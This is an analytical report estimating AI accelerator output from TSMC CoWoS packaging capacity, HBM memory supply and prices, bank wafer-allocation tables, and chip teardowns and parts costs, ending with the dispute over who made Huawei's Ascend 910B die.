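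In May 2026, TSMC also said its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. From about 10,000 wafers a month in 2022, growth of 80% a year would bring capacity to 189,000 in 2027, in line with analysts' recent estimates of 170,000 to 200,000. But the result depends heavily on the 2022 figure, and starting from 8,000 would give 151,000.

### How many chips fit on a packaging wafer

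The conversion to chips takes one more step:

chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Packaging yield now has little effect on production estimates. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) puts it above 98%, and Epoch AI assumes 95% to 99% for the mature version of the process. The number of packages per wafer varies much more, because fewer large packages fit on a wafer.

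华尔街见闻 reports that MediaTek, which is helping Google produce its TPU v8t, will need 180,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027 for 3.6 million of the chips, or 20 per wafer.

Nvidia and TSMC do not publish how many Blackwell or Rubin base layers fit on a wafer, so analysts estimate the number from the layout. Epoch AI adds up the area of the dies and the 11 by 11 mm memory stacks, estimates the size of the base layer that holds them, and calculates how many base layers fit on a 300 mm wafer. A rough estimate for Blackwell starts with two logic dies, each close to 26 by 33 mm, the largest size a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. Placing them side by side, with four memory stacks along each long edge, requires a base layer of about 52 by 55 mm. Between 14 and 17 of these fit on a wafer, depending on the gaps between parts.

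Rubin is larger. The biggest CoWoS package that TSMC makes in 2026 has 5.5 times the area of a single exposure, and only eight to ten of that size would fit on a wafer. Rubin's figure should therefore be between eight and 17, but that range is too wide to be much use without the package's actual dimensions. The mix of chips is already changing, with Vera Rubin systems bringing in $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

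The same formula can be run backwards, from chips to wafers, to compare sales-based estimates with analysts' estimates of packaging. Epoch AI converted its chip counts for each designer, adjusted for unsold stock, into CoWoS wafers:

| Designer and year | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JPMorgan) |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JPMorgan) |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JPMorgan) |
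| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JPMorgan, all of Broadcom) |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) |

The estimates differ by less than 10%, except for Broadcom, whose total may include chips for other customers. Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia in 2025 is 377,000 wafers, or 58.5% of the supply. Converting this figure back into chips would not test it, because Epoch AI derived it from chip counts.

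### The estimates for 2026 kept rising

In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected TSMC to reach 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, partly because it thought growth in Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments would slow. Epoch AI's table gives a slightly higher range of 90,000 to 110,000. By March 2026, Zeng was reporting a target of 125,000. In July, the bank Mizuho raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave about 130,000 in September.

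Revising the year-end figure from 100,000 to 130,000 raises the straight-line estimate for 2026 from 1.02 million wafers to 1.2 million. The additional 180,000 wafers would hold about 2.7 million Blackwell packages at 15 per wafer. An analyst using the older figure would underestimate TSMC's 2026 output by 15%.

Figures for the end of 2026 are unlikely to move that far again. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so machines ordered after the spring will mostly add capacity in 2027. The 2027 estimates are less certain because TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its equipment orders among suppliers when that article appeared in July.

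Capacity also measures only how much TSMC could package. The four chip designers Epoch AI tracks used 98% to 99% of it around the start of 2025 but only 83% to 86% for the rest of that year. Some of the remainder went to other customers, and some may have stood idle. Idle capacity is probably a smaller problem in 2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It was reportedly still short in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

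### What the banks' allocation tables count

Banks also estimate how many CoWoS wafers each customer will need. 华尔街见闻 published Morgan Stanley's breakdown, in thousands of wafers:

| Customer | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | 1,222 |
| Broadcom | 300 | 484 |
| AMD | 130 | 530 |
| Amazon (two product lines) | 88 | 126 |
| MediaTek | 40 | 180 |
| Marvell | 17 | 64 |
| GUC, a chip design firm | 14 | 60 |
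| Xilinx, owned by AMD | 10 | 10 |
| Cisco | 5 | 6 |
| **Morgan Stanley total** | **1,384** | **2,682** |
| **UBS total** | **1,307** | **2,475** |

The article rounds Nvidia's 2027 figure to 1.2 million wafers, but it also gives an increase of 442,000, which makes the exact figure 1.222 million. With that figure, the column adds up. Morgan Stanley's total is 6% above UBS's for 2026 and 8% above it for 2027. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about packages per wafer. Nvidia's 780,000 wafers would make 7.8 million accelerators at ten per wafer and 11.7 million at 15.

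Both results wrongly assume that every wafer goes into accelerators. Nvidia also uses CoWoS for its Quantum and Spectrum network switch chips and its Vera general-purpose processor (CPU). Vera alone may need over 100,000 wafers for 5.75 million processors, although Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* puts Vera shipments at around 5 million. Broadcom's allocation covers its own network chips as well as Google's TPUs.

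AMD is the clearest case, because its Venice CPU is expected to need 270,000 wafers in 2027, up from 50,000 in 2026. Morgan Stanley's total of 530,000 wafers for AMD appears to include these. If it does, CPUs account for about half the total, and counting all the wafers as accelerator wafers would roughly double the estimate of AMD's accelerators. AMD's other wafers may also yield fewer chips than before, because its MI455X accelerator takes up more packaging capacity per chip. CPU demand partly explains why Nvidia's share of total packaging falls from 56% to 46%, as Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, also reported from Morgan Stanley's research. That fall does not necessarily mean that Nvidia will have a smaller share of accelerators.

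The tables also record demand, which exceeds what TSMC can deliver. 华尔街见闻 put the shortfall at about 20% in mid-2026 and expected it to narrow to 10% by the end of the year. If TSMC's capacity rises from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month over 2027, it would produce 1.98 million wafers that year, 700,000 fewer than Morgan Stanley's total.

Other companies could package much of that 700,000. ASE and Amkor, the two largest outside packagers, plan to expand from 50,000 CoWoS-type wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 80,000 a year later, which comes to 780,000 over 2027. AMD already relies mainly on them for Venice. UBS includes such companies in its forecast of industry capacity, which rises from 160,000 to 250,000 wafers a month. If capacity grows steadily, that gives 2.46 million wafers, almost exactly UBS's estimate of demand. The size of the expected shortage in 2027 therefore depends largely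 on whether the capacity estimate includes packaging outside TSMC, and on whether ASE and Amkor expand on time.

Companies other than TSMC also have CoWoS-type capacity, so an analyst who divides a customer's total wafers by TSMC's capacity will get that customer's share wrong. DIGITIMES projected in *Tech Forum 2025* that these other companies would hold 31% of the world's CoWoS-type capacity by late 2026, up from 26% two years earlier.

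### DIGITIMES's forecast of 26 million

DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026), published in November, directly forecasts industry shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027. TSMC is forecast to package 85.8% of them, which would be about 22.3 million, with other companies packaging the remaining 3.7 million.

A month earlier, DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) gave the breakdown behind a nearly identical total. Its growth rates also make it possible to work out the figures for 2026:

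| | 2026 (millions, derived) | 2027 (millions) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high-end accelerators | 15.8 | 25.95 | 64.5% |
| Custom chips | 7.2 | 15.26 | 110.9% |
| Nvidia | 7.7 | 9.10 | 18.2% |
| Google | 3.4 | 8.01 | 134% |

Nvidia's 7.7 million for 2026 averages 1.9 million a quarter, somewhat more than its revenue suggests. The rough counts from revenue were 1.4 million for the quarter to April and 1.9 million for the quarter to October.

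Comparing these figures with Morgan Stanley's shows that growth in wafers is a poor guide to growth in chips. Nvidia's packaging demand rises 57% in 2027, but its accelerator shipments rise only 18%. Dividing chips by wafers gives 9.9 chips per wafer in 2026 and 7.4 in 2027. Larger packages, more CPUs, and orders that TSMC cannot fill would all lower the ratio. Subtracting 100,000 wafers for the Vera CPU raises the 2027 figure to about eight, the low end of the range estimated from Rubin's size.

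Google's figures suggest a similar gap for Broadcom. If MediaTek supplies 3.6 million of Google's 8 million TPUs, Broadcom would supply the other 4.4 million. At 20 TPUs per wafer, Broadcom would need 220,000 wafers, less than half of its allocation. Broadcom could use the rest for network chips and other customers' designs, but its TPUs may also need more packaging per chip than MediaTek's.

The forecast is uncertain. DIGITIMES's 2025 forecast for TSMC's packaging capacity was far too low, and the company warns that shortages of memory, circuit boards and the glass cloth used in chip substrates could still hold back shipments in 2027. The totals also depend on which chips are counted. *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* (DIGITIMES, 2025) gives a 2024 total of 30.5 million "data center AI chips", a category that includes server CPUs, network chips and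 cheaper GPUs.

### Chips made but not yet sold

Nvidia sells most of the chips in one quarter's production count during the next quarter. Epoch AI dates each component to match how its supply is measured. It counts a logic wafer when TSMC completes it, because TSMC's revenue comes from shipments, and counts packaging when the chip enters the packaging line, because the chip takes up capacity from then on.

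Suppose Nvidia sells 1.6 million chips in one quarter and 1.9 million in the next. Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the quarter before, so packaging in the first quarter amounts to:

(⅓ × 1.6) + (⅔ × 1.9) = 1.8 million chips

That is 12.5% more than Nvidia sold in the same quarter, with no build-up of unwanted stock. Errors in the assumed delay matter most when the factories are full. For the first quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of demand and supply are so close that many of its simulations require more CoWoS capacity than TSMC had.

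Epoch AI lacked Nvidia's sales figures for early 2026 when it estimated production for late 2025, so it used the company's $21.4 billion of inventory in January instead. The three parts of that inventory represent different amounts of factory work. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the GPU-related raw materials are memory, which has not yet used any wafers or packaging at TSMC. It assumes that 70% of the work in process has entered packaging and the rest has used only logic wafers. Finished goods, at $8.8 billion, have used both wafers and packaging. Nvidia counted this inventory almost four weeks after the end of December, so it includes some production that belongs to 2026.

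The 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported in stock at the end of 2025 account for $2.4 billion of the finished goods, at Epoch AI's estimated production cost of $3,480 each. If the other $6.4 billion were all Blackwells costing, say, $7,000 each to make, Nvidia would also have held about 900,000 of those. If other products made up a quarter of the finished goods by value, the number of Blackwells would fall to about 600,000.

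Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell the Blackwells within about a quarter, so they mainly affect timing. Nvidia was apparently waiting for permission to export the H200s to China, and they could stay in stock for much longer. Epoch AI used its judgement to divide their production among the quarters of 2025, assigning 45% to the third, based on when Nvidia was probably winding down the H200.

Nvidia's supply commitments, its promises of future purchases from suppliers, are a poor guide to current production. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia's cost of sales that quarter was about $29 billion (a quarter of its $115.8 billion revenue), so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at the current rate. In August, $160 billion of them were for memory alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops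 $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, and that amount can rise with memory prices even if the number of chips stays the same.

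## Memory supply as a second check on production

An accelerator cannot ship without its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so HBM supply limits the number of accelerators just as TSMC's packaging capacity does. Outside China, nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The amount each chip needs is public: 80 gigabytes for an H100, 141 for an H200, 192 for a B200 and 288 for a B300.

The limit is most informative when memory is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 66% of the world's HBM by value in 2024, so there was enough memory for many more chips than they made. Its estimates rise to about 90% for 2025 and 97% for the last quarter of that year, which put their output close to the limit.

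### Rebuilding the market from one supplier

Memory makers don't publish how many gigabytes of HBM they ship, but they sometimes reveal what they earned from it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* turns this into an estimate of the whole market:

HBM market = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's market share

The market shares are quarterly estimates by Counterpoint Research. For SK Hynix, Epoch AI first has to work out HBM revenue from DRAM revenue. SK Hynix said HBM made up roughly 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. If a supplier had $10 billion of DRAM revenue and 40% of it came from HBM, its HBM revenue would be $4 billion. If it also held 55% of the HBM market, the whole market would be worth about $7.3 billion ($4 billion ÷ 0.55).

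Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for its fiscal quarter ending in late August 2025. The Machine Behind AI, an unsigned online guide to the industry, puts Micron's share of the HBM market at 21% in the second quarter of 2025. Dividing the revenue by that share gives a total market of about $9.5 billion, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter. The match is partly luck, because the share comes from an earlier quarter than most of the revenue.

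An error in market share also matters more when the share is small. The market was $10.5 billion if Micron's true share was 19%, and $8.7 billion if it was 23%. The same two-point error in SK Hynix's share, which was about 62% at the time, would change the result by only 3%. But SK Hynix's "roughly 30%" is imprecise, and a true figure of 28% or 32% would change the estimate by 7%.

Epoch AI chose whichever supplier gave the better evidence for each quarter:

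| $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Sum | Micron's annual figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 18.4 | 18 |
| 2025 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 35.1 | 35 |

The sums agree closely with Micron's statements about the size of the market, and Goldman Sachs put the 2025 market at $36 billion. Epoch AI used the annual totals to keep its quarterly estimates consistent, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI trusts the annual totals more than its estimate for any single quarter.

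### From dollars to chips

Converting the market into chips takes a price per gigabyte and an amount of memory per chip. At $15 a gigabyte, $35 billion buys 2.33 billion gigabytes. Dividing by 288 gives 8.1 million B300s, or 7.9 million if 3% of packages fail. The real output of 2025 was a mixture of chips, so the table shows what the same money would have supplied if all of it had gone into one model:

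| Price per gigabyte | Gigabytes (billions) | B300s (millions) | B200s (millions) | H200s (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3.50 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 24.8 |
| $12 | 2.92 | 10.1 | 15.2 | 20.7 |
| $15 | 2.33 | 8.1 | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| $20 | 1.75 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 12.4 |

The limit changes by a factor of two between $10 and $20 per gigabyte, but later evidence allows a narrower price range. 快科技's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026) puts the price of HBM3E, the type in the B300, at about $1.50 per gigabit, or $12 per gigabyte. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gives TrendForce's 2026 average for all HBM as $1.67 per gigabit, or a little over $13 per gigabyte. The August edition of TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) describes a dip in the average price in 2026, so the 2025 average was probably slightly higher. A range of $12 to $15 per gigabyte therefore seems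 reasonable for 2025, which narrows the limit to between 8.1 million and 10.1 million B300s.

The limit is lower for chips sold in 2025 because of the eight-week lag between packaging and sale. Those chips used memory from roughly November 2024 to November 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this supply was worth $31.6 billion, enough for 7.3 million B300s at $15 a gigabyte.

Some memory also sits in stock, so an analyst who assumes that all HBM shipped went straight into chips will overestimate production. If three-quarters of Nvidia's $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026 was for GPUs, and half of that was HBM, Nvidia had $1.4 billion of memory not yet packaged into chips, enough for 330,000 to 410,000 B300s. TrendForce reported in February 2026 that inventories were building up while chip upgrades were delayed.

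This calculation needs separate counts of H100s and H200s, because a million H100s need 80 million gigabytes of memory, while a million H200s need 141 million. Epoch AI estimates the mix by fitting an S-shaped curve to public statements. It estimates that H200s made up about 5% of combined shipments in the second quarter of 2024, 55% in the fourth, and 85% in the first quarter of 2025. One of its data points comes from a US rule of January 2026 that capped H200 exports to China at half of cumulative US sales. Bloomberg reported that the cap could allow up to a million chips, from which Epoch AI infers that Nvidia had made about two million H200s. Subtracting the 700,000 in stock at the end of 2025 would leave 1.3 million already shipped.

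### Who used the memory in 2025

Epoch AI multiplies its chip counts by the memory in each chip to estimate each designer's share. TrendForce has published shares for the same year:

| Share of HBM by value, 2025 | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| All four | 90% | 95% |

Nvidia's share was 46% in 2024, and its HBM spending almost tripled from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion as it moved to chips with more memory. The two estimates are close for Nvidia but further apart for AMD. Three percentage points of the market is about $1 billion, which at $15 a gigabyte would buy the memory for 240,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each. That is more than half the 310,000 to 470,000 MI300Xs AMD probably sold in 2024.

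The more demanding test is whether the memory needed for all the estimated chips fits within the supply. It does for 2025, when the four designers needed $31.5 billion of HBM, leaving about $3.5 billion for everyone else. Epoch AI puts the probability that demand exceeded supply at around 5%.

However, this balance depends on the price. Epoch AI takes supply directly in dollars but calculates demand by multiplying gigabytes by an assumed price. If the true price was 11% higher than Epoch AI assumed, the same chips would have used the entire $35 billion, leaving nothing for other buyers. A price 10% lower would cut the four designers' share to 81%.

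The unassigned $3.5 billion would have covered the memory for the 460,000 Blackwell packages by which Jensen Huang's total exceeded Epoch AI's, even without reducing the count of other chips. Those packages would have needed between $1.1 billion of HBM (192 gigabytes each at $12 per gigabyte) and $2 billion (288 gigabytes each at $15). Huang's total could therefore be right, but so could Epoch AI's lower one, because estimates of memory supply are too uncertain to settle a difference of that size.

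In late 2024 the unassigned amount was much larger, at $2.65 billion out of a quarterly market of $7.5 billion. Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China that month. At 16 gigabytes a stack and $12 to $15 a gigabyte, they were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, at least half of the unassigned amount. That amount fell to about $940 million the next quarter. The controls have since limited how many accelerators Huawei can make and made the supply figures easier to use for US chips.

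### Supply and prices in 2026

The Chinese brokerage 国金证券 (Sinolink) expects the HBM market to grow 58% to $54.6 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *集邦咨询预计2027年存储器供应持续吃紧，同年HBM混合平均售价同比增幅可达121%* (2026). That implies $34.6 billion for 2025, in line with Micron's figure. The same forecast puts HBM at nearly 40% of the DRAM market, which implies a total market of about $140 billion. But S&P Global (2026) cites analysts who expect SK Hynix alone to earn $147 billion from ordinary DRAM in 2026. Sinolink probably estimated the 40% share before ordinary DRAM prices rose.

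The $54.6 billion forecast itself is more plausible. At TrendForce's average price, that would buy 4.1 billion gigabytes of memory. DIGITIMES's forecasts imply 15.8 million high-end accelerators in 2026, so each would have about 260 gigabytes. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) says that custom chips are moving to 216 or 288 gigabytes and that Nvidia's Rubin has about as much memory as its predecessor. So the two forecasts are roughly consistent, although some of the memory will go into stock, failed packages and chips that DIGITIMES does not count.

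HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, became a large part of supply only late in the year. SK Hynix expects it to overtake HBM3E in both shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). In June, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) raised its forecast of Samsung's HBM4 shipments and lowered SK Hynix's, because of qualification delays and a shift of capacity towards ordinary DRAM. The shift made financial sense because, by TrendForce's estimate, a wafer of ordinary server memory had earned more than a wafer of HBM since the first quarter.

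HBM prices fell behind because suppliers set them in annual contracts. Nvidia opened talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers still had the stronger position, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). The large rise comes in the contracts for 2027, for which Samsung was asking about $4 per gigabit for HBM4. At an industry conference in August, the investment bank Cantor heard that SK Hynix had set different prices for different customers (박, 2026, *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*).

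| Price | Per gigabit | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| All HBM, 2026 average (TrendForce) | $1.67 | $13 |
| All HBM, 2027 average (TrendForce) | $3.70 | $30 |
| HBM4, 2027 range (TrendForce) | $3.00–5.50 | $24–44 |
| HBM4, Samsung's offer for 2027 | $4.00 | $32 |
| HBM4, SK Hynix to Nvidia (Cantor) | $4.00 | $32 |
| HBM4, SK Hynix to Broadcom (Cantor) | $4.50 | $36 |
| HBM4, SK Hynix to AMD (Cantor) | $5.00 | $40 |

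Other forecasts for 2027 are lower. In August, UBS expected the average HBM price to rise by 79%, and analysts in the Korean press expected more than 50%, according to TrendForce. From the 2026 average, those increases would bring the price to about $24 and $20 a gigabyte, respectively.

### How rising prices distort the counts

Revenue is a poor measure of volume when prices rise this fast. The analysts cited by S&P Global expect SK Hynix's revenue from ordinary DRAM to grow 362% in 2026 and its price to rise 265%. Dividing the revenue multiple by the price multiple (4.62 ÷ 3.65) gives a 27% increase in memory shipped. An analyst who used the previous year's price would conclude that shipments had more than quadrupled.

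The same problem applies to HBM revenue in 2027. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts 50% to 60% more HBM by volume. Combined with a price increase of 122%, that would more than triple HBM revenue. The volume that a given revenue represents also depends on the buyer. At Cantor's prices, a billion dollars would buy 31 million gigabytes for Nvidia but only 25 million for AMD.

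The method based on SK Hynix's DRAM revenue no longer works without fresh disclosures. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 104.6 trillion won, or about $79 billion. If DRAM was 80% of that and HBM was still 40% of DRAM, HBM revenue would be $25 billion. At a 60% market share, the HBM market would be $42 billion in a single quarter, compared with the $54.6 billion forecast for the whole year. HBM's share of DRAM revenue must have fallen sharply, because ordinary DRAM became much more expensive.

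SK Hynix's market share has also changed. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook it in HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. If SK Hynix's share was 40%, an analyst who still assumed 60% would underestimate the market by a third.

Scarcity is also changing the amount of memory in each chip. Nvidia planned to give Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, 384 gigabytes in stacks of 12 memory layers, but by August it was considering stacks of eight. With the same memory dies, eight-layer stacks would give each GPU 256 gigabytes, so the same memory supply would be enough for 50% more GPUs. SK Hynix told investors that customers want fewer layers so that they can build more accelerators from limited HBM (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). It added that denser dies in the next version, HBM4E, would offset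 much of the lost capacity. DIGITIMES expects 64.5% more accelerators in 2027, slightly above the growth in memory that TrendForce forecasts. Together, the two forecasts would be consistent with a 3% to 9% fall in average memory per chip.

Higher memory costs also affect GPU counts estimated from Nvidia's revenue. At TrendForce's average prices, 288 gigabytes of memory will cost about $4,700 more in 2027 than in 2026. The 2025 GB300 price of $43,200 would rise by 11% if Nvidia passed on only that cost, or by 43% if it earned a 75% gross margin on it. Bloomberg reported in August that Nvidia planned to increase server prices by more than 15% in early 2027. If Nvidia's revenue per GPU rises by 15% and an estimator keeps using the old price, the GPU count will be 15% too high.

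## What teardowns and parts costs reveal

To count chips from wafers or memory, an analyst has to know what each package contains. Nvidia publishes much of this information. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has released so little about some of its Ascend accelerators that outsiders have had to buy one and take it apart, a process called a teardown. Once analysts know the parts, they can estimate what a chip costs to make and, by assuming a profit margin, what it sells for.

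### What a teardown measures

The research firm TechInsights began publishing its analysis of Nvidia's B200 in March 2025. Its engineers removed the GPU from a Supermicro server and found eight stacks of SK Hynix memory and two logic dies, each close to the largest size that a single lithographic exposure can print, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). A month later, TechInsights (2025) reported that each stack held eight memory dies and that TSMC had made the logic dies on a 4 nm process. The B200's 192 gigabytes of memory are therefore spread over 64 dies of 3 gigabytes each.

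SemiAnalysis has since opened a rival laboratory. Its first public report, by Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, covers a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and shows what each technique contributes:

- Markings on a package identify the maker and sometimes the date. One memory package came from CXMT, a Chinese company, in week 45 of 2025.
- X-ray scans give the approximate size of the memory dies inside the package.
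- Photographs of the exposed logic die give its area, about 140 mm², and the layout of its processor cores.
- Cross-sections under an electron microscope give the dimensions of the transistors. The rows of logic cells were 228 nanometres tall, compared with 252 on the previous process from SMIC, China's leading foundry, and 240 on a comparable TSMC process.

The cross-sections help trace a die to its factory because foundries' processes differ in these dimensions. Ahmad and Wagner treat their smallest measurements as approximate, since they come from "a handful of cuts".

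Examining a finished chip doesn't reveal its price, yield or production volume. The chip passed its factory tests, so it gives no indication of how many others failed. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted low yields if Huawei made large AI dies on the process used for the Kirin 9030. That prediction rests on the newness of the process and the limits of SMIC's equipment rather than a measured yield, which can't be obtained from one phone.

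### The parts cost of a B200

A bill of materials lists each part of a chip with its estimated cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the main amounts below. The last amount is the total minus the others, and Epoch AI estimates that total at between $5,700 and $7,300.

| Item | Formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 × wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield) | $900 |
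| Memory | gigabytes × price per gigabyte | $2,900 |
| Packaging | Nvidia's packaging spending ÷ good packages | $1,100 |
| Failed packages | (logic + memory) × (1 ÷ packaging yield − 1) | $1,000 |
| Circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | sum of the parts | $500 |
| **Total** | | **$6,400** |

For the logic dies, Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000, a die size of about 800 mm² and a yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. A standard approximation gives the number of dies that fit on a wafer:

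dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here *d* is the usable diameter of the wafer and *A* is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. With a usable diameter of 294 mm, the formula gives 85 − 23, or 62 dies. At a 60% yield, 37 of them work and each costs about $460, so a pair costs a little over $900. The pair would cost about $1,370 at a 40% yield and $780 at 70%.

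The memory calculation is simpler: 192 gigabytes at $15 each cost $2,880. Epoch AI's price range of $14 to $17 gives $2,700 to $3,300.

TSMC does not publish what it charges Nvidia for packaging, so Epoch AI estimates it from TSMC's total advanced packaging revenue. It assumes that CoWoS brings in 70% to 85% of that revenue and that Nvidia uses 63% to 70% of CoWoS capacity. It then multiplies Nvidia's share by up to 1.3, because Blackwell's large packages probably cost more per wafer than average. Together, these ranges mean Nvidia could account for 44% to 77% of the revenue. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's spending by 4.5 million to 5 million Blackwell packages, allowing for a higher packaging cost on the B300.

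The price of a wafer gives a second estimate of the packaging cost. Epoch AI elsewhere prices a wafer of CoWoS-L, the version used for Blackwell, at $17,000. If 15 packages fit on it, each costs about $1,130, close to the $1,100 above. The agreement is useful because the $1,100 figure depends on an estimate of how many Blackwells Nvidia shipped, so using it to count Blackwells would be partly circular.

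To cost the dies and memory lost in failed packages, Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield between 65% and 95%. The $1,000 in the table corresponds to about 79%:

$3,800 × (1 ÷ 0.79 − 1) ≈ $1,000

At a 95% yield, the loss is $200 per good chip, and at 65% it is about $2,050. This part of the estimate is probably the most outdated. If the yields of more than 98% reported for CoWoS in 2026 apply to the B200, the loss falls below $80 and the total falls to about $5,500.

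By contrast, memory prices have risen. TrendForce forecasts an average of $30 a gigabyte in 2027. At that price, the B200's 192 gigabytes would cost $5,760, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for producing the whole chip. Even before those increases, Epoch AI estimates, memory's share of component spending on Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The late 2025 share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the estimates for all the components are wrong in the directions that change it most.

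The H20 offers a partial test of such estimates. Epoch AI estimated the number of unsold chips by dividing Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down by a parts cost, which didn't require guessing Nvidia's profit margin. The result matched the range of 600,000 to 700,000 in outside reports. Dividing the write-down by the reported counts gives a cost of $2,700 to $3,200 per H20. But the H20 belongs to the Hopper generation, which uses the older, more mature form of packaging, so the match is only weak evidence about Blackwell's packaging losses, the least certain item in the B200 estimate.

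### From cost to price

Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after the cost of production. A chip with a 75% margin sells for four times its cost, and one with an 80% margin sells for five times its cost:

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

| Gross margin | Cost $5,700 | Cost $6,400 | Cost $7,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | $21,100 | $23,700 | $27,000 |
| 75% | $22,800 | $25,600 | $29,200 |
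| 80% | $28,500 | $32,000 | $36,500 |
| 85% | $38,000 | $42,700 | $48,700 |

Epoch AI uses margins of 75% to 80%, which give a B200 price of roughly $25,000 to $32,000, or $22,800 to $36,500 including uncertainty in cost. Raising the margin from 75% to 80% adds 25% to the price, while moving from the middle of the cost range to the top adds 14%. A billion dollars of revenue therefore represents 39,000 B200s at a 75% margin or 31,000 at 80%.

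It is hard to choose the right margin, and the other two in the table give B200 prices almost $20,000 apart. Nvidia's overall margin has been about 73%, but that includes servers and racks, whose other parts probably have lower margins than the GPUs. SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 alone above 85%, at a time when Nvidia faced little competition.

Epoch AI estimated the B200's margin by comparing its parts cost with reported prices of $30,000 to $40,000. Those prices imply margins of 79% to 84%, which Epoch AI summarises as about 80%. Using that 80% to calculate a price gives a figure near the bottom of the reported range, but it adds no new evidence because the margin came from those prices. A seller can also change its price when demand shifts, even if its costs stay the same. Epoch AI calls the method "arguably" less credible than financial reporting, and for the B200 a reported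 price is clearly the better input. Parts costs are more useful for chips with few reported prices, such as Google's TPUs.

### Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C

US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence since September 2020, so most observers assumed that SMIC made the Ascend 910B. Photographs of the die seemed to support this. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* (Tom's Hardware) described clear differences between the 910B and the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made, and attributed the newer chip to SMIC.

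In October 2024, TechInsights instead found that TSMC had made the processor die in the Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card. It bought a card and ground down the processor for analysis, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) confirmed only that TechInsights had taken apart "at least one" of the accelerators. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and Huawei said it had never launched the 910B.

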